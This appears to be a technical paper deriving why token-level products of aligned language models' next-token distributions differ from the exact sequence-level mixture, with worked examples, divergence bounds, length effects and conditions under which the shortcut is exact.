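# Multiplying Next-Token Distributions versus Sampling the Sequence-Level Mixture of Aligned Language Models

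## Background: aligned models, their sequence-level mixture and the token-level shortcut

Developers tune different versions of a language model toward different objectives, such as being helpful or avoiding harm. Someone who wants to blend these qualities can train another model, or can run the existing ones side by side and combine their predictions as they generate text. The usual way to combine them is a weighted product. Before each token (a word or a piece of a word), a program raises each model's next-token probabilities to a power that reflects the importance of that model's objective, multiplies the results across models, rescales the products to sum to one, and picks a token from the resulting distribution.

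According to a formula from alignment theory, the best possible blended model is a weighted product of the specialised models. The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses and rescales once across all of them, whereas the program rescales at every token. These two operations generally lead to different distributions over responses, so the formula does not by itself justify the program's method.

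### How a model assigns a probability to a response

At each step the neural network turns the prefix h (the prompt plus the tokens generated so far) into one real number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

π(s | h) = exp(ℓ(s | h)) / Σ_s′ exp(ℓ(s′ | h))

where ℓ(s | h) is the logit of token s. A logit is therefore the log-probability of a token plus a constant that depends on h but not on s. It follows that adding the weighted logits of several models and then applying softmax is the same operation as multiplying their weighted probabilities and rescaling. The models have to share a vocabulary for this to make sense.

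The probability of a whole response y = (y_1, …, y_T) comes from the chain rule:

π(y) = π(y_1 | h_1) · π(y_2 | h_2) · … · π(y_T | h_T)

Here h_t is the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of the response, and y_T is a special marker that ends the response. A response of three tokens with next-token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model in this way, as a probability distribution over strings. The end marker has a probability at every step, like any other token, so one distribution covers both short and long responses.

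The factorization makes the log-probability of a response easy to compute and independent samples easy to draw, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Sampling one token at a time is exact for a single model because its next-token distributions are the conditionals of its distribution over whole responses. Sampling token by token from the product of two models' next-token distributions does not guarantee exact samples from their sequence-level mixture.

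### The optimum for one reward

Alignment in this setting starts from a reference model π_ref, typically one that has already learned from human demonstrations. A reward function r_i scores whole responses, and training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

E_π[r_i(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the log of π(y)/π_ref(y). It penalizes departures from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is too strong, the model barely changes, but Liu and colleagues warn that if it is too weak, the model over-exploits the reward and loses abilities such as coherence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback optimizes this objective using a separate reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

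Over all possible distributions, the maximizer has a closed form:

π_i(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i

with Z_i the sum of the numerator over all responses. To see why, solve this equation for r_i and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z_i − β · KL(π ‖ π_i). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π = π_i is the best choice. The rewriting also puts a price on every other choice: a distribution π falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_i). The same holds for any reward, including a blend of several.

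### The optimum for a weighted sum of rewards

Suppose now that M objectives matter, with non-negative weights w_i that sum to one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the goal as the same objective with Σ_i w_i r_i(y) in place of the single reward, and they train a separate model for every choice of weights. That gets expensive. People can want any number of different weightings, and for a model with 7 billion parameters Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, report training runs of 18 hours on three workers. There are usually only a handful of objectives, on the other hand, so one model per objective is affordable. Hence the appeal of a formula that gives the blended optimum in terms of models that already exist. It takes three lines:

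p*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(y)/β)

p*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · Π_i [π_i(y)/π_ref(y)]^w_i

p*(y) = (1/Z) · Π_i π_i(y)^w_i, where Z = Σ_y Π_i π_i(y)^w_i

The first line is the closed form with the blended reward. The second replaces each exp(r_i(y)/β) with π_i(y)/π_ref(y), which equals it up to the constant Z_i. In the third, the powers of π_ref cancel because the weights sum to one. Otherwise, a factor π_ref(y)^(1 − Σ_i w_i) stays in the product. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) derives this general version.

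The result p* is the sequence-level mixture, a weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities for whole responses. A response needs reasonable support from every model to get a high probability under p*. For example, with two equally weighted models, a response with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01 gets 0.02 before division by Z, while one with probabilities 0.05 and 0.0002 gets about 0.003, although the arithmetic means of the two pairs are nearly equal. Chan and colleagues make this precise by characterizing the normalized product as the distribution over strings that minimizes the weighted sum of KL divergences to the component models.

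The derivation assumes that each π_i is the exact optimum for its reward, at a common β, but real training only approximates this optimum. Shi and colleagues show that if each model's log-probability for every response is within L of the exact value, the mixture of the imperfect models falls short of the true optimum by at most 2·e^C·L in units of β, where C is a cap on the KL divergence of the models from the reference. (The factor e^C is unnecessary, because the product and its normalizer can each be wrong by a factor of at most e^L, which gives 2L directly.) Keeping L small is difficult because errors accumulate along a response. An error of 0.01 nats per token, always in the same direction, makes L equal to 2 after 200 tokens. The bound applies to the product of whole-response probabilities with its single normalizer, not to a program that multiplies next-token probabilities.

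Nobody can compute Z by brute force, because it is a sum over strings of every length, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^901 strings of 200 tokens alone.

### The token-level shortcut

The way around Z is to apply the same weighted product to the next token only:

q(s | h) = Π_i π_i(s | h)^w_i / c(h)

The local normalizer c(h) is a sum over the vocabulary, so it is quick to compute. Sampling from q(s | h) token by token until the end marker appears defines a distribution over whole responses, the token-level product q. In Chan and colleagues' terms, q is the best compromise between the models at each prefix separately, while p* is the best compromise over complete responses.

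Adding the logits of several models predates the theory above. Liu and colleagues cite 2015 work that mixed in a monolingual language model to improve machine translation. Two 2024 papers added the argument that, for aligned models, the sum of logits approximates a known optimum.

One of them is the paper by Shi and colleagues, which introduced Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD). It starts from the exact sequence-level optimum and concedes that its normalizer is out of reach. Shi and colleagues then change the question. They no longer ask for a distribution to sample from but for one response, the most probable under the reference model among those whose blended reward is high enough, and a theorem shows that the response with the largest unnormalized product solves this problem for a suitable reward threshold. Finding that response would still mean searching through all of them. At this point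 comes the step that matters here: the paper proposes greedy search, which turns the response-level formula into a token-level one "without much performance loss". No bound or citation accompanies the remark. For KL-regularized models the resulting rule is

next token = argmax over s of Π_i π_i(h, s)^w_i

where π_i(h, s) is the probability that model i gives to the response so far followed by s. The part contributed by the earlier tokens is the same for every candidate s, so the rule reduces to choosing the token with the largest weighted sum of logits. Their appendix describes a somewhat more general procedure, a beam search that keeps several partial responses alive and ranks them by the unnormalized product, but the experiments used a single beam, which is greedy search. In the conclusion Shi and colleagues are more guarded and list token-level decoding as a limitation that "may lead to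 degraded performance".

Decoding-time Realignment (DeRa), the method of Liu and colleagues, approximates the model that alignment to a single reward would have produced with a different β, without retraining. The closed form also gives the optimum at strength β/λ, which is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 − λ) · π(y)^λ, where π is the model aligned at strength β. This is again a geometric mixture over whole responses, with the reference and aligned models as its components. Liu and colleagues call its normalizing constant intractable and, under the heading "Autoregressive approximation", switch to a next-token version with a separate normalizer at every prefix. They prove that this version equals the softmax of λ times the aligned logits plus (1 − λ) times the reference logits. It takes twice the time and memory of ordinary decoding because both models must run for every token.

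Both the name and Liu and colleagues' use of the method are more candid than MOD's remark. They don't expect DeRa to match a retrained model perfectly, but they expect it to perform similarly enough to find promising values of β, at which a developer can then retrain. An approximation can be accurate enough for that search and still sample poorly from p*.

DeRa also extends the product to weights that an ordinary average would not allow. It returns the reference model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1, but the experiments go up to λ = 10, where the reference has weight −9 and the combined logits lie far beyond those of either model. Goodfire's *model diff amplification*, a method for surfacing rare unwanted behaviour in fine-tuned models, takes the logits after post-training and adds α times the change that post-training made to them. This is DeRa's rule with λ = 1 + α.

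### Greedy decoding and sampling

MOD and DeRa compute the same kind of combined logits but choose the next token differently. MOD takes the top token, so a given prompt and set of weights always yield the same response. DeRa samples from the combined probabilities, so it has a genuine distribution over responses, and one can at least define its KL divergence from other distributions. Because MOD "does not yield a sampling policy", Shi and colleagues could not measure how far it diverges from the reference model and printed example responses instead.

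Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response even with a single model. Suppose the model starts a response with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A there are ten equally likely endings, while after B one ending has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response of probability 0.06, but the most probable response starts with B and has probability 0.36. So MOD's greedy output may differ from the response prescribed by its theorem, even where q and p* are the same distribution.

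A second reason to distinguish greedy decoding from sampling is that greedy experiments can't detect some changes to the sampling distribution. For example, multiplying all the weights in MOD's rule by ten leaves the top token unchanged at every prefix but would make the product distribution much more concentrated. Good rewards for greedy MOD are therefore evidence about one path through the combined models, but little evidence about whether samples from q resemble samples from p*.

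### Current use

The shortcut is still standard in 2025 and 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, most ensembling approaches combine next-token distributions and avoid the string-level product. *Merge and Guide* (2025) identifies MOD as the most relevant earlier work, *LLMdoctor* (2026) includes it as a baseline with separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the experiments in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) run MOD's official code with greedy decoding. Hamidieh and colleagues' PoEM method aims to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. They derive the sequence-level product as the exact answer for linear combinations of rewards, then decode with the token-level rule. They acknowledge that the two are not identical in general.

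Any distribution falls short of the optimum p* by β times its KL divergence from p*, so sampling from the token-level shortcut q loses β · KL(q ‖ p*) in units of reward. The remaining questions are how large this divergence is and when it is zero.

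## Derivation: what the token-level product leaves out

The divergence between the token-level product q and the sequence-level mixture p* arises from the way each sampler chooses its next token. Both start from the weighted product of the models' probabilities for a next token s after a prefix h:

f(s | h) = Π_i π_i(s | h)^w_i

The token-level product rescales f to sum to one. Exact sampling from p* first multiplies f by another factor, which depends on everything the models could still generate after s. Steps below without a named source are calculations the reader can check by hand.

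In a small example, two models have weight one half each, and every response consists of two tokens, each either a or b. Both models give a and b a probability of 0.5 each as the first token, and again as the second token after a. They differ only after b, where model 1 gives 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b, and model 2 gives the reverse.

### Sums over one token and sums over whole completions

The local normalizer c(h) is the sum of f over the next token:

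c(h) = Σ_s f(s | h)

In the example, f is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for each token at the start of a response and after a, so c = 1 in both cases. After b, f is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each token, so c(b) = 0.6.

With non-negative weights that sum to one, c(h) can't exceed 1, because each token's weighted geometric mean probability is at most its weighted arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means sum to one over the vocabulary. It equals 1 only if all models with positive weight give the same next-token distribution. With two models, −log c(h) equals a Rényi divergence between their next-token distributions, up to a factor that depends only on the weights. Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, with the KL divergence as a limiting case. Mild disagreement leaves c(h) close to 1. For example, two equally weighted models that give 0.57/0.43 and 0.43/0.57 to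 a pair of tokens have c(h) = 0.99.

Adding up the logarithms of c over all the prefixes of a response, including the one just before the end marker, gives the accumulated log normalizer:

S(y) = Σ_t log c(h_t)

S is zero for a response if the models agree at every token, and each disagreement lowers it. In the example, S is 0 for aa and ab, and log 0.6 ≈ −0.51 for ba and bb.

The continuation value V(h) replaces the sum over one token with a sum over all completions of h. For each completion, multiply the f values of its tokens, then add the products. A complete response has nothing left to add, so its V is 1. To get a recursion, group the completions by their first token s. All the completions in a group share the factor f(s | h), and what remains is the sum over completions of the longer prefix hs:

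V(h) = Σ_s f(s | h) · V(hs)

The global normalizer Z is the value of V before the first token. In the example, V(a) = 1 and V(b) = 0.6, so Z = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

Setting V(hs) = 1 for every token s in the recursion turns its right-hand side into c(h). The local normalizer is therefore what the continuation value would be if the models agreed perfectly from the next token onwards. Since they may not, V(h) ≤ c(h). At the start of the example, c is 1 but V is 0.8, because the models disagree only at the second token and c sums over only the first.

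### The exact next-token rule

p* can be sampled token by token, even though it has a single normalizer for whole responses. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) prove in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* that every distribution over strings has an equivalent next-token form. The probability of a token after a prefix is the total probability of all strings that start with the prefix followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all strings that start with the prefix.

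Applied to p*, the theorem gives the exact rule in two lines. The responses that start with h all contain the f values of the tokens already in h. Call the product of these F(h). The total probability of those responses under p* is then F(h) · V(h) / Z. Dividing the total for hs by the total for h cancels everything except

p*(s | h) = f(s | h) · V(hs) / V(h)

The token-level rule, for comparison, is

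q(s | h) = f(s | h) / c(h)

The token-level product leaves out the factor V(hs), which measures how closely the models' distributions over the rest of the response after s match. In the example, the exact probability of starting with a is 0.5 × 1/0.8 = 0.625, whereas under q it is 0.5. The two rules give the same probabilities for the second token because V is 1 for every complete response. After b, both give each token 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

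All the error in the example therefore occurs at the first token, where the two models agree exactly. A developer who checked only the prefixes where the models disagree would find no error. The disagreement after b should make b less likely as the first token, but q has no term for this effect.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Weighted product | p* | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
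| ab | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

V changes the next-token distribution only when it differs between candidate tokens. If V(hs) is 0.001 for every s, the common factor cancels and the two rules agree at h, however much the models disagree later.

The exact rule is difficult to apply because V(hs) is as hard to compute as Z. Chan and colleagues instead use the product of the models' prefix probabilities, which amounts to setting V to 1 in this notation.

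The same missing factor appears in other kinds of decoding. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions of a text in no fixed order, and derives the exact next step when the probability of the whole text is raised to a power. The exact score is the ordinary sharpened token score plus a "suffix lookahead correction", the total weight of the completions still reachable after that token. This correction corresponds to log V(hs).

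In constrained decoding, a program masks every token that would break a rule and rescales the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model generates three fair coin flips, written 0 or 1, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/3. Masking one digit at a time instead gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Both first digits are allowed, so the program splits the probability evenly between them, although two valid strings start with 0 and only one starts with 1. V, the valid share of continuations, is 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1, so exact sampling would choose 0 as the first digit twice as often as 1.

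Chan and colleagues show the effect with text from GPT-2. They multiplied the model's predictions after two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to look for physicists who were also authors. Compared with the sequence-level product, the token-level product put too much probability on completions such as "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan." Chan and colleagues explain that words like "a" are likely after both prompts, so the token-level product favours them at the start even when few full completions suit both prompts. They also scored the same 200 completions with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the sequence-level product and 0.090 with the token-level one.

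The size of that gap calls for some caution. Chan and colleagues found the 200 completions with a beam search that kept strings with high token-level scores, so those scores may vary little within the sample, which alone would lower their correlation with any other measure. The result also comes from one pair of prompts on one small model. The error does lean towards generic openings, as the formula predicts, because an opening that suits both models can have a large f and still lead to continuations on which they disagree.

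### The same term as a value function

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. Text generation fits this description if the prefix is the state, the next token is the action and the reward r_i arrives at the end of the response. The "soft" version of the Q-function includes the penalty for leaving the reference model. By the closed form for one reward, the best regularized reward obtainable from a prefix h onwards is

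U_i(h) = β log E_ref[exp(r_i(y)/β) | h]

where the average is over completions of h drawn from the reference model. The soft Q-value Q_i(h, s) of a token is U_i(hs), the value of the prefix to which that token leads. The model aligned to r_i then satisfies

π_i(s | h) = π_ref(s | h) · exp((Q_i(h, s) − U_i(h))/β)

Take the weighted product of these models. The terms U_i(h) do not depend on s, so they drop out when a program rescales, and the token-level product turns out to choose tokens in proportion to π_ref(s | h) · exp(Σ_i w_i Q_i(h, s)/β). In other words, it acts on the weighted sum of the Q-functions. An optimal sampler for the blended reward must act on the Q-function Q* of the blended reward, and this is a different function:

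Q*(h, s) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(h, s) + β log V(hs)

We can verify the formula by substituting π_i(z | hs) = π_ref(z | hs) · exp((r_i − U_i(hs))/β) into V(hs) for every completion z. The sum becomes exp((U*(hs) − Σ_i w_i U_i(hs))/β), where U* is the soft value for the blended reward, and taking the logarithm gives the extra term.

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, studied this problem for agents that combine skills such as walking and juggling. They call the weighted sum of Q-functions "optimistic" because each Q_i assumes that all later actions will serve reward i, and the sum assumes that all of these optimal returns can be achieved at once. This matches the formula, where V is at most 1 and the extra term is never positive. They also observe that the assumption is nearly right when the separate policies stay close to each other in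 the states they visit, and fails when they diverge.

The coin-like example illustrates this optimism. Let the reference model give 0.25 to each of the four responses. In units of β, the reward behind model 1 is then 0 for aa and ab, log 1.8 ≈ 0.59 for ba, and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for bb. The reward behind model 2 has the last two values swapped. Under reward 1, the soft value after b is β log(0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0, equal to the value after a. The same is true under reward 2, so the averaged Q-values are 0 for both tokens and q gives them equal probability. But the better response starting with b is ba under reward 1 and bb under reward 2, so no single response starting with b gets the higher reward from both. Under the averaged reward, ba and bb both score −0.51β, so the true value of starting with b is −0.51β, which is β log V(b).

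Hunt and colleagues' theorem contains the same correction in a more general setting, with random transitions and discounted rewards. They write the optimal Q-function for a mixture of two rewards as the weighted sum minus a term C, and define C by a recursion over future steps. If one removes the discount, makes each action lead to a single known state, and sets C = −β log V(hs), their recursion becomes the recursion for V. Their objective also rewards entropy where alignment penalizes divergence from a reference model, but the difference vanishes on adding β log π_ref(s | h) to the reward of every token. Because the weights sum to one, this extra reward survives the averaging unchanged. (Their remedy, divergence correction, consists in learning C.)

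### The size of the bias

The next-token rules show where q goes wrong, and multiplying them along a response shows by how much. The token-level product divides by c(h) at every prefix, so the total factor is exp(S(y)), while p* divides once by Z:

q(y) = F(y)/exp(S(y)) and p*(y) = F(y)/Z

q(y)/p*(y) = Z/exp(S(y))

Hamidieh and colleagues state the same identity, solved for p*, in an appendix on their token-level decoder. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) derive the corresponding result in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* for a sampler that sharpens a single model's next-token probabilities with an exponent α. The local normalizer is then the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to α, and the product of these normalizers over the response again appears where the sequence-level distribution has a single constant.

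Since the probabilities p*(y) sum to one, rearranging the identity gives Z = E_q[exp(S)], the average of exp(S) over samples from the token-level product. q gives a response too much probability when its exp(S) is below this average, meaning the models disagree more along it than along a typical response. In the two-token example, q gives ba and bb 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 times their probability under p*, and aa and ab 0.8 times theirs.

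The identity also holds for the coin-flip strings. Multiplying the allowed shares along each string gives exp(S), which is 1/2 for 001 and 010 and 1/4 for 100. Z is 3/8, the proportion of all eight strings that are valid. The ratio Z/exp(S) is therefore 3/4 for 001 and 010 and 3/2 for 100. Multiplying these ratios by 1/3 gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the probabilities that masking produces.

Taking the logarithm of q(y)/p*(y) and averaging over q gives the divergence:

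KL(q ‖ p*) = log Z − E_q[S] = log E_q[exp(S)] − E_q[S]

The right-hand side compares the log of an average with the average of a log. By Jensen's inequality it is never negative, and it is zero only if S takes the same value for every response that q can generate. When S varies little, expanding the exponential gives

KL(q ‖ p*) ≈ ½ · Var_q(S)

In the example, log 0.8 = −0.223 and the average of S is half of −0.511, or −0.255. The divergence is therefore 0.032 nats. Half the variance of S is 0.033, so the approximation is good here.

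If the models also gave 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 after a, they would disagree more than before, but the bias would disappear. S would be log 0.6 for every response, Z would be 0.6, and both q and p* would give each response probability 0.25. The bias arises because the models disagree more along some responses than others. A low average c(h) does not by itself indicate how far q is from p*. If c were 0.9 at every token and every response were 100 tokens long, Z would be about 0.00003, but q would still be exact.

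The divergence caused by uneven disagreement grows with response length. In a longer version of the example, ten tokens follow the first one. After token a, the models agree on all ten, and after token b, they give 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 at each of them. The continuation value V(b) is now 0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, and Z is about 0.503. The exact mixture starts with token a 99.4% of the time, while q still does so only half the time. The divergence is log 0.503 + 2.554 ≈ 1.87 nats, almost sixty times its earlier value. The variance formula, half the variance of S, gives 3.3 nats, which is much too high, so it is of little use when the disagreement is this lopsided. Each additional token of disagreement adds about 0.26 nats to the divergence.

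The reverse divergence, KL(p* ‖ q), equals E_p*[S] − log Z, which is only 0.66 nats in the ten-token case. It stays below log 2 ≈ 0.69 however long the disagreement lasts, because p* always concentrates on responses to which q gives at least half of their proper probability. This divergence matters for correcting the samples afterwards. Hamidieh and colleagues note that weighting each sample from q by exp(S(y)) makes the samples represent p*, and Chan and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples required for such a correction grows exponentially with KL(p* ‖ q). In the ten-token example a few samples would be enough, even though uncorrected sampling goes wrong half of the time. In other cases, p* puts most of its probability on the few responses on which the models agree, but q rarely generates them, so a small batch of samples may contain none.

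*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses the same weights for a product of one model's answer predictions under several lines of reasoning. It sums the logarithms of the missing normalizers to get S(y), and notes that the correction has no effect with a single sample, because weights matter only relative to one another. Sampling a token from q(s | h) multiplies the weight by c(h), whichever token is drawn. Chan and colleagues prove that this makes q the best proposal when each step is judged by itself, since the update has no variance given the prefix. All the variance in S comes from earlier token choices, which determine the prefix.

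### The shortfall in regularized reward

We can also compute the loss of regularized reward, β · KL(q ‖ p*), directly. In the two-token example, q gives 0.25 to every response, just as the reference model does, so multiplying the two tuned models' next-token probabilities has undone the tuning of both. The KL penalty of q is therefore zero, and its regularized reward is its average blended reward, −0.255β. The regularized reward of p* is β log 0.8 = −0.223β. The difference is 0.032β, which matches β · KL(q ‖ p*). In the ten-token version, the loss is 1.87β.

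The regularized blended reward of any distribution π equals a constant minus β · Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i). The weighted sum of divergences reaches its minimum, −log Z, at p*. For q it equals −E_q[S], which is larger by KL(q ‖ p*).

The token-level product q loses *regularized* reward relative to the exact mixture p*, but its plain reward can be higher. Suppose a reference model gives probability 0.5 to a response x and 0.25 each to y and z, and β = 1. Both rewards are 0 for x. The first reward is 2 for y and 0 for z, and the second is 0 for y and 2 for z, so the blended reward is 0 for x and 1 for y and z. Suppose also that y and z share a first token that differs from x's. Then p* generates y or z 73% of the time, and q does so 81% of the time, because each model alone gives their shared first token more probability than the blended reward justifies. The average blended reward is therefore 0.73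 under p* and 0.81 under q. But q is also further from the reference model, and its regularized reward is lower by 0.016. A comparison of rewards that ignores this distance could thus make the token-level product look better than the optimum.

### Response length

Even if the models disagree to the same extent at every prefix, S varies when responses have different lengths. Let c(h) = 0.99 everywhere, the value for the 0.57/0.43 models. A response of T tokens, counting the end marker, then has S = T · log 0.99. The ratio q(y)/p*(y) for a 500-token response is larger than the ratio for a 100-token response by a factor of

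0.99^(−400) ≈ 56

The exact mixture penalizes a response for the models' disagreement at every token, so a longer response needs correspondingly more support from the models. The token-level product renormalizes at each step, which removes this penalty, so the extra 400 tokens add none.

A change of this size can greatly alter the typical length of a response. Suppose that q ends the response with probability 1/300 at every step, so its responses average 300 tokens. Suppose also that c = 0.99 everywhere, which means the models disagree too mildly for anyone to detect it from a single token. The recursion for V then has the same solution at every prefix, V ≈ 0.248. The exact rule ends the response with probability 0.0133 at each step, so its responses average 75 tokens. The divergence between q and p* is 1.6 nats.

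This example also shows why identical local normalizers do not guarantee that the token-level rule is exact. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) considers one model with sharpened token probabilities and states that no token-level temperature reproduces the sequence-level power distribution unless the normalizers are identical across all reachable prefixes. Identical normalizers are not enough if responses vary in length, because their product over the whole response must be the same for every response, as Meng and colleagues' version of the argument requires.

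The bias against ending holds beyond the case of constant disagreement. A complete response has V = 1, so the exact probability of the end marker after h is f(end | h)/V(h), while the token-level probability is f(end | h)/c(h). Since V(h) ≤ c(h), the token-level product never gives the end marker a higher probability than the exact rule does at the same prefix. But q need not write longer responses on average, because the two samplers reach different prefixes. p* may favour long responses on which the models agree, while q more often produces short ones on which they disagree.

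In extreme cases, a response sampled from q may never end. Cotterell and colleagues call a next-token model "tight" if the responses it generates are finite with total probability one. The token-level product of two tight models is not always tight. For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only one ordinary token and the end marker. At odd steps t, model 1 ends the response with probability 0.5 and model 2 with probability 4^(−t), and at even steps the two swap these values. Each model stops with probability one, but their token-level product ends at step t with a probability of roughly 2^(−t), so about 40% of its responses go on forever. The sequence-level mixture is still a proper distribution over finite responses. A limit on the number of tokens removes the problem in practice, and the formulas for KL(q ‖ p*) assume such a limit or some other guarantee that q stops.

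These effects reverse when one of the weights is negative, as in decoding-time realignment with λ above 1. The local normalizer is then at least 1, so disagreement raises S. If c = 1.01 at every token, the token-level product makes a 500-token response about 54 times too unlikely relative to a 100-token one. The sum Z may also be infinite, in which case the sequence-level mixture does not exist. Cotterell and colleagues call a scoring function normalizable when its sum over all strings is finite. Z is finite if the aligned model is the exact optimum for a bounded reward, because its probabilities then never exceed the reference model's by more than a fixed factor. Training that only approximates the optimum does not guarantee this, and a program that multiplies next-token probabilities would run as usual even if the sequence-level mixture did not exist.

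## Proofs: when the token-level product is exact, and how far off it can be

Suppose the token-level product q stops with probability one. Since q(y)/p*(y) = Z/exp(S(y)), where S(y) is the sum of log c(h) along the response y, q equals p* if and only if S(y) is the same for every response with positive probability. That shared value is then log Z.

Equivalently, V(hs) must not depend on the next token s at any prefix h the models can reach. The exact rule and the token-level rule agree for every s if and only if V(hs) = V(h)/c(h), and the right-hand side does not contain s. In that case V starts at Z, grows by a factor of 1/c(h) with each token and reaches 1 at the end of the response, so the local normalizers multiply to Z for every response the models can write.

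Ordinary language models almost never satisfy this. A softmax gives the end marker a positive probability at every prefix, including the very first. Ending the response at once gives V = 1, so V(s) would also have to be 1 for every other first token s. With positive weights that sum to one, V(s) is 1 only if the models assign identical probabilities to everything after s. Two softmax models can therefore differ on the first token and nowhere else if q is to be exact. (The error may still be tiny. An end marker with a probability of one in a billion breaks the condition but costs next to nothing.)

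### Cases that meet the condition

Identical models meet it trivially, as does a mixture with all the weight on one model. Both have c(h) = 1 everywhere.

One-token answers, such as a multiple-choice letter or a yes/no verdict, also meet this condition if the program restricts each model to the allowed answers. Every allowed token then completes the response, so V(hs) is 1 for all of them. In longer responses of fixed length, q gives the last token the right probabilities given the prefix, but it may generate the prefixes with the wrong probabilities. Any bias in a page of reasoning therefore carries over to the verdict at the end.

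The third case is fixed-length responses whose tokens are independent. Each model's prediction then depends only on the position, so c does too, and S is the same sum for every response. q can also be exact without independence. If model 1 gives 0.9/0.1 after a and 0.1/0.9 after b, and model 2 gives the reverse each time, the second token depends on the first, but c is 0.6 in both places and q is exact. It is enough for the models to disagree equally after every prefix of the same length, but there is no reason to expect this in written language.

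### Models that act on different parts of a response

A more interesting case comes from Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*. They combine a base model p_b with k specialised models and sample each token from

p_b(s | h) · Π_i [p_i(s | h)/p_b(s | h)], rescaled to sum to one.

Each specialist has exponent 1 and the base model has exponent 1 − k, so the product targets the sum of the specialists' rewards, not their average.

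Their first theorem assumes "factorized conditionals". The positions of a response split into blocks, one per specialist and one for the base model. Specialist i differs from the base model only inside block i, and the blocks are statistically independent. At a position in block j, every ratio p_i/p_b with i ≠ j equals 1, and p_b cancels against the denominator of the remaining ratio, leaving p_j, which already sums to one. So c(h) = 1 at every prefix, S is 0 for every response, and the token-level rule samples the sequence-level product exactly. This exactness doesn't require the blocks to be independent. Independence further implies that each block of the output has the distribution its own specialist would have given it, which Kumar and colleagues call a projective composition.

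Fixed blocks are unrealistic for text, so in the second theorem, where each specialist starts and stops acting may depend on the prefix. In Kumar and colleagues' example of trigonometric proofs, the base model does algebra, one specialist applies sin²x + cos²x = 1, and another applies sec²x − tan²x = 1. Each specialist matches the base model except on one stretch of the proof. If these stretches never overlap ("joint factorizability"), the same cancellation occurs and c(h) is again 1. This holds for responses of any length, because no token adds anything to S.

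Exactness depends on the exponents, however. If model i has weight w_i and the base model takes the remainder, then where only specialist 1 is active, the product is p_1^w_1 · p_b^(1 − w_1). This sums to one only if w_1 is 0 or 1 or the two models agree. For example, two specialists might each have weight one half, with all models giving the first tokens a and b equal probability and agreeing after a. After b, specialist 1 gives 0.9/0.1 for ten tokens while the other models give 0.5/0.5. The product then sums to c ≈ 0.894 at each of these tokens, and 0.894^10 ≈ 0.33. As a result, the exact mixture starts with b 25% of the time, but the token-level product does so 50% of the time. With Kumar and colleagues' exponents, both would give 50%. Fixed, independent blocks each behave like a short response, so fractional weights are safe only if S is constant within every block, as it is in one-token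 blocks.

The theorems therefore have little bearing on averaged objectives, the usual subject of multi-objective decoding. With these objectives, q is biased relative to the exact mixture even when the specialists don't overlap, because the exact mixture gives less probability than q to prefixes that trigger a specialist.

The experiments test the rule with greedy decoding, so they don't measure a sampling distribution. In one, Kumar and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on strings of 16 characters. The base model copied the string, one specialist replaced every A with K, and the other replaced every M with B. The combination made both replacements correctly on every unseen string they tested. This task satisfies the assumptions almost by construction.

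The other experiment combined the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 with two fine-tuned versions, for mathematics and for coding. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Benchmark | Base | Coding model | Mathematics model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
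| MBPP+ (programming) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

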